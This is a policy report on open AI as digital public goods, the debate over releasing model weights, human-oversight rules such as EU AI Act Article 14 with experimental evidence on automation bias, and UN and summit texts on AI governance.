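In 2023 the Alliance and UNICEF convened a group of experts to adapt the standard to AI. *Community of Practice Recommendations for Assessing AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Gimpel) contains the group's non-binding advice. The group favoured a yes-or-no test based on the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. It was more flexible about training data. Developers who could not publish everything might offer a subset, samples, synthetic data or instructions for applying for access.

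The council in charge of the standard chose a stricter rule. In *AI systems as digital public goods*, Mirón Torres (2025), the Alliance's chief technology officer, set out what an AI developer must now publish:

- all the data used to train, validate and test the system, under open licences;
- the code, under licences approved by the Open Source Initiative;
- the model's architecture and weights, on open-source terms.

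Developers must also document the system's intended uses, performance, known weaknesses and data sources. They must explain how they tested for bias and security problems, what misuse they considered, and what they did about the risks they found. Mirón Torres acknowledged that the data rule was "a high bar" and might reduce the number of systems that qualified.

The new rules are much better for checking openness than safety. Anyone can check whether a dataset is available for download, but reviewers assessing harm depend largely on developers' reports of their own tests. Stinckwich and colleagues note that the expert group proposed no independent way to verify these reports.

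Published accounts differ on how many AI systems have passed. In the foreword to the June 2026 study by Stinckwich and colleagues, Tshilidzi Marwala wrote that "not a single AI system" had formal recognition under the standard. The main text refers to "very few" solutions that the Alliance had "tentatively approved", but elsewhere says that as of 2025 the Alliance had identified none that fully met the standard.

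*What datasets have been classified as Digital Public Goods?* (2024) counted four entries under "AI Model" on the Digital Public Goods Alliance's *DPG Registry* in both February 2022 and March 2024, before the standard was revised. No AI system fully met the revised standard in 2025. By late 2026 the registry listed three AI systems among its 243 entries, as reviewed products rather than tentative ones, so Marwala's statement no longer holds.

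On October 29, 2026, the Alliance launched a separate collection called "DPGs for AI", with resources for people who build AI, including language datasets, safety-testing tools and a platform for comparing models. This collection should not be added to the count above.

### What the United Nations University study found

The Asian Development Bank, a member of the Alliance, commissioned the study to find out why so few AI systems qualified. Stinckwich and colleagues held a workshop with 25 participants in June 2025, reviewed the literature and rules, and then interviewed experts for 30 to 60 minutes each. They report 21 interviewees, although their table of participants lists 20. In January and February 2026 they surveyed 37 experts to see whether the interview themes held more widely.

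Nine of 20 interviewees said AI needed its own definition of a digital public good, four said it didn't, and seven wanted to extend the existing one. They also disagreed about what openness is for. One policymaker from a developing country compared a digital public good to a railway or a water supply, which the government provides and guarantees to everybody. A technical expert from a developed country wanted a system that people can use without dealing with any third party, including its owner. The first approach gives control to a public authority and the second to each user.

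Survey respondents rated ten attributes from 1 to 5. "Freely accessible" scored highest, with an average of 4.70, and "free of charge" scored lowest, with 4.03. Respondents from countries less prepared for AI gave "free of charge" an average of 4.46, compared with 3.79 among the others. That gap could easily be chance, although it makes sense that cost matters more where budgets are smaller. Judging by the averages, the less prepared group had only about 13 people, and the gap is roughly twice its standard error in a comparison of ten attributes.

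Stinckwich and colleagues also found that people who rated "open-source" as more important tended to rate public benefit as less important. They took this as a sign of tension between maximum openness and safe, beneficial results. The sample of 37 answers is small for that conclusion, since a correlation weaker than about 0.33 would not be statistically significant by the usual test. The ratings also measure only what experts value, so they don't show that open systems do less good.

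The researchers found participants through professional networks, LinkedIn and referrals from the bank and the UN's technology office, not by random sampling, so the study provides little evidence about the patients, farmers or pupils these systems are supposed to help. It is more useful as a record of where specialists disagree and why.

### Three ways to be "open"

Companies and journalists often call a model "open source" when the developer has published only its weights. The Digital Public Goods Alliance's *Open data for public interest AI* describes this as a misuse of the term. An open-weight model can come without training data and under a licence that limits its use. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1, for example, set conditions on naming and required very large platforms to ask for separate permission.

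The Open Source Initiative's definition, released in October 2024, is stricter. Besides the weights, a developer must provide the code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer does not have to release the data itself.

The Model Openness Framework, also from 2024, breaks a model's development into 17 components, such as weights, training code, datasets and test results, and sorts models into three ascending classes: Open Model, Open Tooling and Open Science. A developer can move a model up a class by publishing more components under open licences.

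If the makers of the hospital triage tool from the first section publish everything except the patient records they trained it on, whether the tool counts as a digital public good depends on whose test they apply.

| Test | Training data required | Result for the triage tool |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | None | Passes |
| Open Source Initiative's definition | A detailed description | Passes if the description is good enough |
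| Model Openness Framework | Open data for the top class, Open Science | Falls below the top class |
| Digital Public Goods Standard | All of it, under open licences | Fails |

Stinckwich and colleagues regard the last result as a mistake, arguing that an all-or-nothing rule shuts out systems built for social benefit whenever privacy, community rights or the law prevents full release. They would use the Model Openness Framework to describe how open a system is, not to decide whether it qualifies, and would accept supervised access to sensitive data. For instance, a data trust could hold the hospital's records, decide which researchers may examine them and answer for any misuse.

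The Alliance replied within days of the study's release. In *Navigating Alignment in AI Systems as DPGs*, Gimpel and Mirón Torres (2026) defended openness as "a threshold" and set it at the framework's top class. They argued that open training data makes the checks on relevance, platform independence and harm meaningful, and that exceptions would gradually weaken all three. They conceded that some useful systems trained on sensitive data could not qualify for now, but said arrangements for looking after data should improve before any change to the rule.

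Both sides have a point, partly because they want to use the label for different purposes. A government choosing software needs to know what it can inspect and change, so a graded description is more useful to it than a pass or a fail. A funder who wants to reward openness needs a clear requirement that companies cannot argue their way around. But requiring all the data to be open can discourage developers from working on health, where the need is great and the records are private. In March 2026 the Digital Public Goods Alliance (2026) promised to review the data rule in the second half of the year. Its report on the November members' meeting mentions AI several times but does not mention any change to the rule.

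### What it takes to run a free model

Even a model that passes every test of openness may be out of reach. To answer questions at a practical speed, a large model normally has to fit in the memory of the chips that run it. The memory needed for the weights is easy to estimate:

memory for weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

minimum number of chips = memory for weights ÷ memory of one chip, rounded up

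DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters. At one byte each, the weights occupy 671 gigabytes. The model therefore needs at least nine chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, more than the eight that commonly come in one server.

| Bytes per parameter | Memory for the weights | Minimum number of 80-gigabyte chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,342 GB | 17 |
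| 1 | 671 GB | 9 |
| 0.5 | about 336 GB | 5 |

Storing each weight in fewer bytes means rounding it, which saves memory but can make the answers worse. The table also leaves out working memory, which grows with the length of each conversation and the number of people using the model at once. DeepSeek-V3 uses only a fraction of its parameters for each word it produces, but this reduces calculation, not memory, because it may use a different fraction for the next word. A model with a trillion parameters would need at least 13 such chips at one byte per parameter. Chips with more memory reduce the number, and an operator can keep some weights in ordinary computer memory if slow answers are acceptable.

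A hospital that cannot buy nine such chips could rent them from a cloud company, but that company could then cut off the service. The Digital Public Goods Alliance reported that the founder of an Indian start-up, speaking at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, said open models had lowered barriers for local developers. The founder added that large technology companies still gained most from these models because others lacked resources.

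In response, the Alliance favours small models built for one task. A model with seven billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up seven gigabytes and fits on a single ordinary graphics card. A clinic that only needs a model to sort referral letters might run one this size itself. Small models also make the data rule easier to meet, because a modest dataset is easier to license than a large part of the internet. But neither size nor licence guarantees that a model is useful. An official from Cambodia told Stinckwich and colleagues that AI that didn't work in Khmer would be useless there. Countries that need larger models could instead use publicly funded computers.

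### The dispute over releasing weights

The safety objection to open models is that nobody can recall published weights, and anyone who has them can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Several experts interviewed by Stinckwich and colleagues feared that malicious users would do this to carry out cyberattacks, develop weapons or spread false information.

The Alliance's standard requires developers to publish the weights and describe the guardrails that prevent misuse, but publishing the weights lets other people remove those guardrails. In a foreword to the study, two Asian Development Bank officials warned that requiring full openness could increase the risk of misuse and so undermine the public interest.

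Some developers have tried to deal with misuse through Responsible AI licences, which let people download a model but forbid uses such as surveillance or disinformation. The Alliance's expert group rejected these licences because they are hard to enforce and conflict with the Open Source Initiative's definition. One interviewee said they could create "a false sense of security". They are unlikely to deter criminals, and careful users such as hospitals may hire lawyers to find out what is permitted.

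Managed access is a stronger safeguard because whoever keeps the weights can withdraw permission after a warning sign, but it also makes users depend on a gatekeeper again. The technical expert who wanted no third-party involvement objected even to a mild clause such as "don't break the law", because users would have to ask the owner which country's law it meant.

One interviewee suggested releasing a model in stages, starting with research papers and the general architecture, then letting people try the model online, and publishing the weights only later. Each stage gives testers time to find dangerous abilities while the developer can still correct them. Publishing the weights is still irreversible, so the delay is only as useful as the testing done during it, and the developer must be willing to stop if the results are bad.

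Defenders of open release often argue that critics should measure marginal risk, which is the risk with the release minus the risk without it. Releasing a model that can explain how to grow a dangerous microbe adds little danger if the same explanation is in textbooks and an attacker's main obstacle is a lack of laboratory skill. The release adds a great deal of danger if the model can guide a beginner through the laboratory work and no other available tool can. The comparison should also include the benefits, because hospitals and security teams can use the same model to protect themselves.

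Almost any tool can be misused, so marginal risk is a better guide than the mere possibility of misuse. But the result depends on the baseline. If each developer compares its model only with the most capable one already released, each increase in risk may look small while the total keeps growing. Evidence is also hard to obtain in advance, since the people who could best show what a model adds may be those who misuse it. Stinckwich and colleagues collected expert opinions about misuse but did not measure it, so their study cannot show how large any model's marginal risk is.

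The argument works well for the small, specialised models the Alliance prefers. A tool that recognises diseased cassava leaves is of almost no use to an attacker, and keeping it closed would hurt farmers. The argument works less well for a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, because it may have dangerous abilities that no released model has. The requirements Mirón Torres set out in 2025 include no limit on capability. The Alliance's reviewers would therefore have to rely on the developer's own account of its tests to decide whether publishing a highly capable model's weights was compatible with doing no harm.

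## Human oversight in law and whether it works, from 2021

In 2021 governments began to turn the general promises of 2019 into rules. That April the European Commission proposed a law that would require human oversight of the riskiest AI systems. In November the member states of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. The Council of Europe, South Korea and China also wrote rules. Most of these texts are based on the assumption that a person who checks a machine's output will catch its mistakes, but experiments give this only mixed support.

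### From recommendation to duty

The UNESCO Recommendation lets people hand decisions to AI for efficiency, but people must make that choice and remain responsible for the result. Under the Recommendation, people should not, as a rule, leave life-and-death decisions to AI. It also counts oversight by the public as human oversight, whereas later laws mostly use the term for one person watching one system. The Recommendation is not binding, but member states report to UNESCO on what they have done to implement it.

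The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. States that ratify it must have "adequate" oversight requirements suited to the context and the risk, and they largely decide what is adequate. The treaty covers public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, a state may either apply the treaty's duties or take different measures. The treaty does not cover national defence. A conference of the participating states, not a court, reviews how they carry it out. The treaty's duties fall on governments, so a patient or job applicant cannot use it to bring a claim directly against a company.

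South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, applies to companies directly. Those that supply "high-impact" AI, in fields such as health care, energy, hiring and lending, must have people manage and supervise it and must keep records of how they do so. The sanctions are light. The government first orders a company that neglects the duty to correct the problem, and can fine it at most 30 million won, about $20,000, if it ignores the order. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

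### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules on oversight. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. The current text of *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to take, or both. These must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used.

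Article 14 then lists five things the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The right-hand column applies them to the hypothetical hospital nurse from the first section, who uses an AI tool that scores patients by urgency.

| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | What this could mean for the nurse |
|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it and notice anomalies | She knows the tool is weak on heart attacks in young adults |
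| 4(b) | Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output | She knows she is likely to accept scores without thinking on a busy night |
| 4(c) | Interpret the output correctly | She knows whether a low score means "not urgent" or "not enough information" |
| 4(d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She gives the patient a different score |
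| 4(e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | She switches the tool off and the department returns to its paper protocol |

The provider has to make this oversight possible, but the deployer, such as a hospital, has to staff it. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must stop using it and inform the provider and the regulator. They must also keep the system's logs for at least six months where they control them. Beyond this, deployers are free to organise their own staff. Neither article sets a maximum caseload, a minimum time per decision or a share of errors that the overseer must catch, though a court might find that a nurse with forty patients an hour lacks "necessary support".

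A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list of names. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The two may work for the same organisation, and one may be the system's own operator, according to a recital (an explanatory passage in the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). The rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats the requirement as disproportionate. This is a large exception because police and border guards are among the most likely users of such systems.

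None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them because technical standards and national enforcement bodies were late.

| High-risk systems | When the oversight duties apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit, policing and emergency triage | December 2, 2027 (originally August 2, 2026) |
| Products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts | August 2, 2028 (originally August 2, 2027) |
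| Systems already on the market before the relevant date | Only if their design changes significantly afterwards |
| Systems intended for public authorities | By August 2, 2030, even if the design has not changed |

A private employer could therefore keep using a hiring tool bought in 2027 for years without any duty under Article 14, as long as nobody redesigned it. Once the duties apply, breaking them can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover (for a large firm, whichever is higher).

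The same regulation softened a duty on training by adding that providers and deployers need not guarantee that any of their staff reach a particular level of understanding of AI. They must still take measures to support that understanding, and Article 26 still requires training for overseers of high-risk systems.

### Who holds control under China's rules

In September 2021 an expert committee under China's Ministry of Science and Technology issued ethical norms for AI. Under these norms, people may refuse an AI service, leave an interaction and halt a system at any time, so that AI always remains under human control. They were guidance, but binding rules soon followed.

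Since March 2022 China has required companies that run recommendation algorithms, such as those behind news and video apps, to give staff a way to intervene manually in what the app shows and to let users turn personalised recommendations off. Companies whose algorithms could sway public opinion or mobilise people must also file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Under rules on generative AI in force since August 2023, a provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the model (for example by retraining it) and report to the authorities. Services able to influence public opinion also need a security assessment.

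Under these rules, the user can leave and the company's staff can change the output, but the state decides what they must change it towards. Staff are supposed to intervene to promote content that fits "mainstream" values, and generative AI must uphold "core socialist values". In Chin and colleagues' terms, the state sets the highest goals, and the company runs the loop of sensing, deciding and intervening that serves them. Under Article 14, by contrast, the European overseer is there to protect the people a system affects. A Chinese news app and a European hiring tool could therefore both be under human control, but the purpose would be to let the authorities correct what citizens read in the first case and to give an applicant a fair hearing in the second.

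### Whether overseers catch mistakes

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, examined 41 such policies. Some banned fully automated decisions, some gave an official the final decision, and some required the official's involvement to be meaningful. Green found that the evidence did not support the assumption that people could provide the oversight required. He also argued that such policies can do harm, because an agency can defend a bad algorithm by pointing to the official who approves its output. He wanted agencies to show in advance that an algorithm was suitable and that the proposed oversight worked, and to submit their justification for public review.

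Two years later, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people and AI working together did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came mainly in decision-making tasks, which are what overseers do. Combining the two improved results when people were better than the AI and worsened results when the AI was better. The experiments dated from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks. If the pattern still holds, adding a human check now lowers accuracy on more tasks than it did then.

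More recent experiments show how this can happen. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people in the United States to screen job applications. In each round they had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Four candidates were qualified, two of them White and two Asian, Black or Hispanic, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. In some rounds, participants saw recommendations from a simulated AI that favoured one racial group. After exclusions, some of them due to a software error in displaying recommendations, 1,526 rounds remained.

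| AI recommendation for high-status jobs | Chance that a participant chose mostly White candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Unbiased | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards White candidates | 75% |
| Always favours White candidates | 90% |
| Moderately biased against White candidates | 25% |
| Never favours White candidates | 9% |

The moderate bias matched what the researchers had measured in real language models, and the participants reproduced it almost exactly. Even people who rated the recommendations as poor followed them to some extent. The setting made the recommendations easy to follow. The participants were online workers on a fixed fee, and the qualified candidates were about equally good, so following the AI never meant choosing someone visibly worse. This matters for oversight because each choice looked reasonable by itself, and the discrimination appeared only in the totals,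 which an overseer who handles one case at a time does not see.

Warning people about a biased AI may not be enough to prevent discrimination. In 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested the idea behind Article 14 on 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Most of the researchers work for the European Commission's research centre. Each participant chose between job or loan applicants in 12 pairs. Some had no AI, some had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some had a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on their AI might lead them to discriminate.

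The professionals followed the two AIs equally often. Without AI, they slightly favoured women. With the fair AI they showed no preference, and with the generic one they favoured men. They did not follow either AI closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although always following the AI would have earned most of them more money. They departed from the recommendations partly to suit their own preferences, so decisions made under human oversight reflected both the AI's bias and the overseers' own. The European Commission (2025) concluded in its summary that human oversight alone is "insufficient to prevent discrimination".

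*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions that a program passed to people because the AI had low confidence in its answers. The AI had got 76 of them wrong. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions it had right. On those it had wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could be chance, and people adopted the AI's wrong answers more often than not. Passing difficult cases to a person therefore gives limited protection if the person sees the machine's answer before forming a view.

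### An invented case: 500 decisions a day

Even a fairly good reviewer can make results worse when the machine is usually right. Suppose a benefits office uses AI to approve or refuse claims, and a reviewer checks all 500 of its decisions each day. In an eight-hour day without breaks, she has just under a minute for each. The AI gets 1% wrong, which makes five errors. She catches 60% of these and also wrongly reverses 2% of the correct decisions:

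- errors removed = 5 × 0.60 = 3
- errors added = 495 × 0.02 = 9.9, or about 10

The office started with five wrong decisions a day and now has about 12. In general, a reviewer reduces the number of errors only if

p × c > (1 − p) × r

where p is the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong, c is the share of errors she catches and r is the share of correct outputs she reverses. With p at 1% and c at 60%, r has to be below about 0.6%.

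| What changes | Errors removed | Errors added | Wrong decisions before and after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 9.9 | 5, then 11.9 |
| She catches every error | 5 | 9.9 | 5, then 9.9 |
| She reverses only 0.5% of correct decisions | 3 | 2.5 | 5, then 4.5 |
| The AI gets 10% wrong | 30 | 9 | 50, then 29 |

With a tool this accurate, even catching every error would not fix the result, but overriding the tool less often would. That restraint is hard to teach because a reviewer told to correct the machine may feel she is failing if she changes almost nothing. The assumed catch rate may also be too high. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites earlier research in which people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems of varying accuracy. Someone who sees 99 correct decisions for each wrong one has little reason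 to stay alert.

Counting errors treats them all as equally serious. If the AI's mistakes leave families without rent money and the reviewer's mistakes cause small overpayments, the review is worthwhile once one of the AI's mistakes does more than 3.3 times as much harm as one of the reviewer's. The human's mistake can also be the more harmful one. Kahn and colleagues recall that in 1988 the combat system of the American warship USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output and shot the plane down.

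A second reviewer could help if she looked only at the 13 or so decisions a day that her colleague wanted to reverse. If she agreed with 80% of the justified reversals and 20% of the mistaken ones, they would remove 2.4 errors and add about two, for a small net gain. The EU's two-person rule for biometric matches instead requires both people to accept the machine's answer before anyone acts on it. If each independently caught 60% of false matches, only 16% would get past both, but the pair would also reject about 4% of true matches, compared with 2% for one person. That tradeoff is reasonable when a false match could get an innocent person locked up. The benefit shrinks if both people have already seen the machine's answer and tend to trust it for the same reasons.

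### The defenders' reply

Defenders of oversight answer that many of these experiments tested the wrong people, because online workers paid by the task are poor stand-ins for professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task, such as guessing whether a stranger would commit another crime. All four studies without bias used experts doing their usual kind of work, and the studies that did find bias among such experts found much less of it. These results fit the defenders' objection, though thirteen studies are a small basis for a general rule.

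Two recent studies of people working with AI on professional tasks are encouraging. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial in which general cardiologists worked with AMIE, a medical AI system. The cardiologists judged that 6.5% of AMIE's responses contained clinically significant hallucinations, meaning statements without a basis in the patient's records. Cardiologists who oversaw the system mostly spotted these, and their assessments had fewer errors overall. The 6.5% figure comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it excludes any hallucinations they missed.

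The other study concerns default judgments, in which a court rules for one side because the other has not responded. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers working with an AI assistant accepted some wrong recommendations but caught most of its mistakes. They gained more from accepting correct advice than they lost from accepting bad advice. For most of the legal requirements they checked, people and AI together did better than the AI alone, a result that Vaccaro and her colleagues had found to be unusual.

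Experience makes people less likely to be misled by wrong AI advice, but does not fully protect them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with advice they believed came from an AI. When the advice was wrong, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 80% to 20%. Among very experienced readers it fell from 82% to 46%. The advice was wrong in 12 of the last 40 scans, far more often than a hospital would tolerate, so the experiment does not show how many errors would occur in ordinary practice.

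Some evidence suggests that training helps. Kahn and colleagues gave a target-identification exercise to 236 cadets at West Point, the American army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public in nine countries who were of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to automation bias and were better judges of how far to trust the algorithm's advice. But the cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, and less than half of those invited took part, so the gap may reflect who joins the army or who answers surveys. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training caused the gap.

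Liability could also make reviewers more careful. In laboratory work published in 2000, the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues found that people made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. It also matters what a reviewer answers for. If the benefits office disciplines her only for errors she misses, she will protect herself by reversing more decisions, and the calculation above shows how harmful that can be. Reviewers' authority matters too. The professionals interviewed by Gaudeul and colleagues saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They asked for clearer instructions on when to override an AI and worried that without feedback they could not judge how decisions had turned out.

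The evidence for better interfaces is less certain. Article 14 refers to tools for interpreting a system's output. Explanations of that output do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats oversight as a problem of organisational design first and interface design second. For the benefits office, that would mean deciding how many cases to send for review, whether the reviewer records her own view before seeing the AI's, and who checks the monthly totals for patterns that don't show in any single case.

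The defenders are right that oversight can work, but their evidence comes from skilled people doing suitable tasks and does not show that appointing an overseer is enough. Article 26 rightly requires overseers to have competence, training, authority and support. Regulators could make it far more effective by requiring deployers to measure what their overseers do, for instance by adding known errors to the queue and counting how many the overseers catch and how many correct outputs they wrongly change.

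### Decisions beyond the overseer's reach

Well-enforced oversight law can ensure that an AI system has an overseer who knows its limits, a working way to stop it, and records that let an investigator reconstruct what happened. It can also identify an organisation that people can hold responsible when they lose a job or a benefit. Because a machine cannot be disciplined or sued, these gains matter even where the overseer does little to improve accuracy.

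The law fits some AI systems better than others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that the usual models of oversight assume a classifier, a program that sorts cases and gives a person its answer. An AI agent that sends messages, changes files and makes purchases may take hundreds of steps before anyone sees a result. Its overseer can approve each step, which soon becomes a formality, or set limits in advance and stop the agent when it crosses them.

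Other decisions are outside the overseer's control, even if the overseer never makes a mistake. The nurse in the invented hospital can correct a score but has no say over the tool's aims, owner or price. The provider has to design its system for oversight but may still retire it for commercial reasons. European authorities can order an unlawful system off the market, but Article 14 does not let them order a foreign company to keep a lawful one running.

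## Human control and shared benefit in United Nations texts, from 2023

A country that depends on imported AI cannot secure its supply by national law alone, so it needs an agreement with the states that control that supply. In 2024 the United Nations General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, adopted three texts that call for human-centred AI and promise to share its benefits. The texts created no duty that a court or treaty body can enforce, but they led the UN to set up a scientific panel and a yearly meeting on AI governance.

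### What the three texts ask of states

The United States introduced resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), which the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote on March 21, 2024. More than 120 other states backed it, according to Mishra's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024).

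Human oversight appears in the eleventh of the resolution's 17 listed items, which concerns AI that makes or supports decisions affecting people. Its examples of oversight include reviewing automated decisions, offering a human alternative and giving redress to those harmed. The Assembly "encourages" states to act on the list "where appropriate, in line with their national priorities and circumstances", so a government that considered oversight inappropriate to its circumstances could do nothing and still act consistently with the resolution.

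On benefits, the Assembly "calls upon" states to help developing countries gain access to AI. It mentions technology transfer, but only "on mutually agreed terms", so a model's owner can still refuse to share it. In its firmest paragraph, the Assembly calls on states to stop using AI that is "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law", but each government judges for itself whether it has any such systems.

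China proposed resolution 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), which the UN General Assembly adopted on July 1. It had more than 140 co-sponsors, according to China Daily's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution on global AI cooperation* (2024). Capacity-building means acquiring the skills, equipment and institutions a country needs to develop and use AI. The resolution describes good AI as "human-centric" but does not mention human oversight. Its language on sharing is more ambitious than the American text's because it calls for states to have "equal opportunities" to design and develop AI as well as use it, while respecting intellectual property.

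Both resolutions include the phrase "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory" to describe a business environment. In March the Assembly recognised a need for collaboration to promote such an environment, and in July it called on the international community to provide one. The United States joined the July consensus while restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China, and the resolution did not oblige it to lift those restrictions.

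The United Nations adopted the *Global Digital Compact* on September 22, 2024, as an annex to the broader Pact for the Future. The compact's fifth objective became weaker during the negotiations. The United Nations' first draft aimed to "govern emerging technologies", including AI, "for humanity". A United Nations revision changed this to "strengthen international governance" of those technologies, and the final text replaced "strengthen" with "enhance". Governing a technology means making rules for it, but states can enhance governance without making rules, for example by holding more meetings.

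| Text | On human oversight | On sharing benefits | Main verbs addressed to states | Deadline and checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 78/265 | "Promoting human oversight" | "Inclusive and equitable access to the benefits" | Encourages, calls upon | No deadline for states, and nobody checks |
| Resolution 78/311 | None; AI should be "human-centric" | "Full enjoyment of artificial intelligence benefits for all" | Encourages, calls upon | The Secretary-General reports once, at the 80th session (2025–26); nobody checks states |
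| Global Digital Compact | A need "to ensure human oversight of technology" | AI governance "for the benefit of humanity" | Recognise, commit | No deadline for oversight; the Assembly reviews the whole Compact at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027 |

The AI tasks with deadlines are assigned to the UN itself because an Assembly resolution on a subject like AI is only a recommendation to governments, while the Assembly can instruct the Secretary-General and set up its own bodies. Both resolutions exclude military AI, so they do not address the weapons debate in which the idea of human control first developed.

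### From safety to access at the AI summits

A series of AI summits outside the UN produced declarations that were no more binding. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park.

| Summit | Who endorsed the declaration | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | Dangers of the most capable models, including problems of control |
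| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries, including the United States, and the EU | Safety, innovation and inclusivity |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India but not the United States or Britain | Inclusive and sustainable AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | Wider access to AI through voluntary programmes |

The names of the meetings also changed, from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley to the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. The South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) describes the Indian meeting as the first of its kind in the Global South and argues that it showed how developing countries' concerns could become central to the agenda. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, had reason to welcome the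 change. Access is also easier to agree on than safety, because a voluntary access programme restricts nobody, while a safety rule restricts the few countries that build the most powerful models.

The longest-lasting result of the Bletchley summit was a series of scientific reviews. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), the countries at the summit gave the mandate for the series, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser for the latest edition. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who leads the series, now also co-chairs the UN's panel.

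### How the panel got its members

States had agreed in the Global Digital Compact to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. The UN General Assembly settled the details on August 26, 2025, again without a vote, in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025). The resolution's main verbs are "establishes" and "decides", since the Assembly was organising the UN's work and not advising governments.

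The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. They write a yearly report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", meaning they can present evidence to governments but cannot tell them what to do. The panel works from existing research, and the resolution gives it no power to demand information from companies.

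The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together with companies, researchers and campaign groups for up to two days a year. Its topics include human oversight and open AI models. Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, write a summary afterwards. The Assembly provided no new money for either body. The UN Secretariat supports both from its existing budget, and donors may contribute. The Digital Cooperation Fund (2026), which the UN runs on donations, helps pay for both through its AI governance programme.

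More than 2,600 people applied to join the panel. In February 2026 the Secretary-General, António Guterres, sent the Assembly his list of 40, and the United States asked for a recorded vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that 117 members voted in favour and the United States and Paraguay voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, which leaves 72 members that did not vote.

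The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and warned against attempts to regulate technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. Several US allies, including EU members, Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea, welcomed the panel. Ukraine also supported it but objected to Russia's nominee, citing his ties to Russian state institutions. China wanted the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". The panel's 40 members include two Americans and two Chinese.

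The change of US president in January 2025 explains much of this shift, since the previous administration had sponsored resolution 78/265. But it is not the full explanation, because the new administration let resolution 79/325 pass without a vote six months before it opposed the appointments.

### The panel on control and concentration

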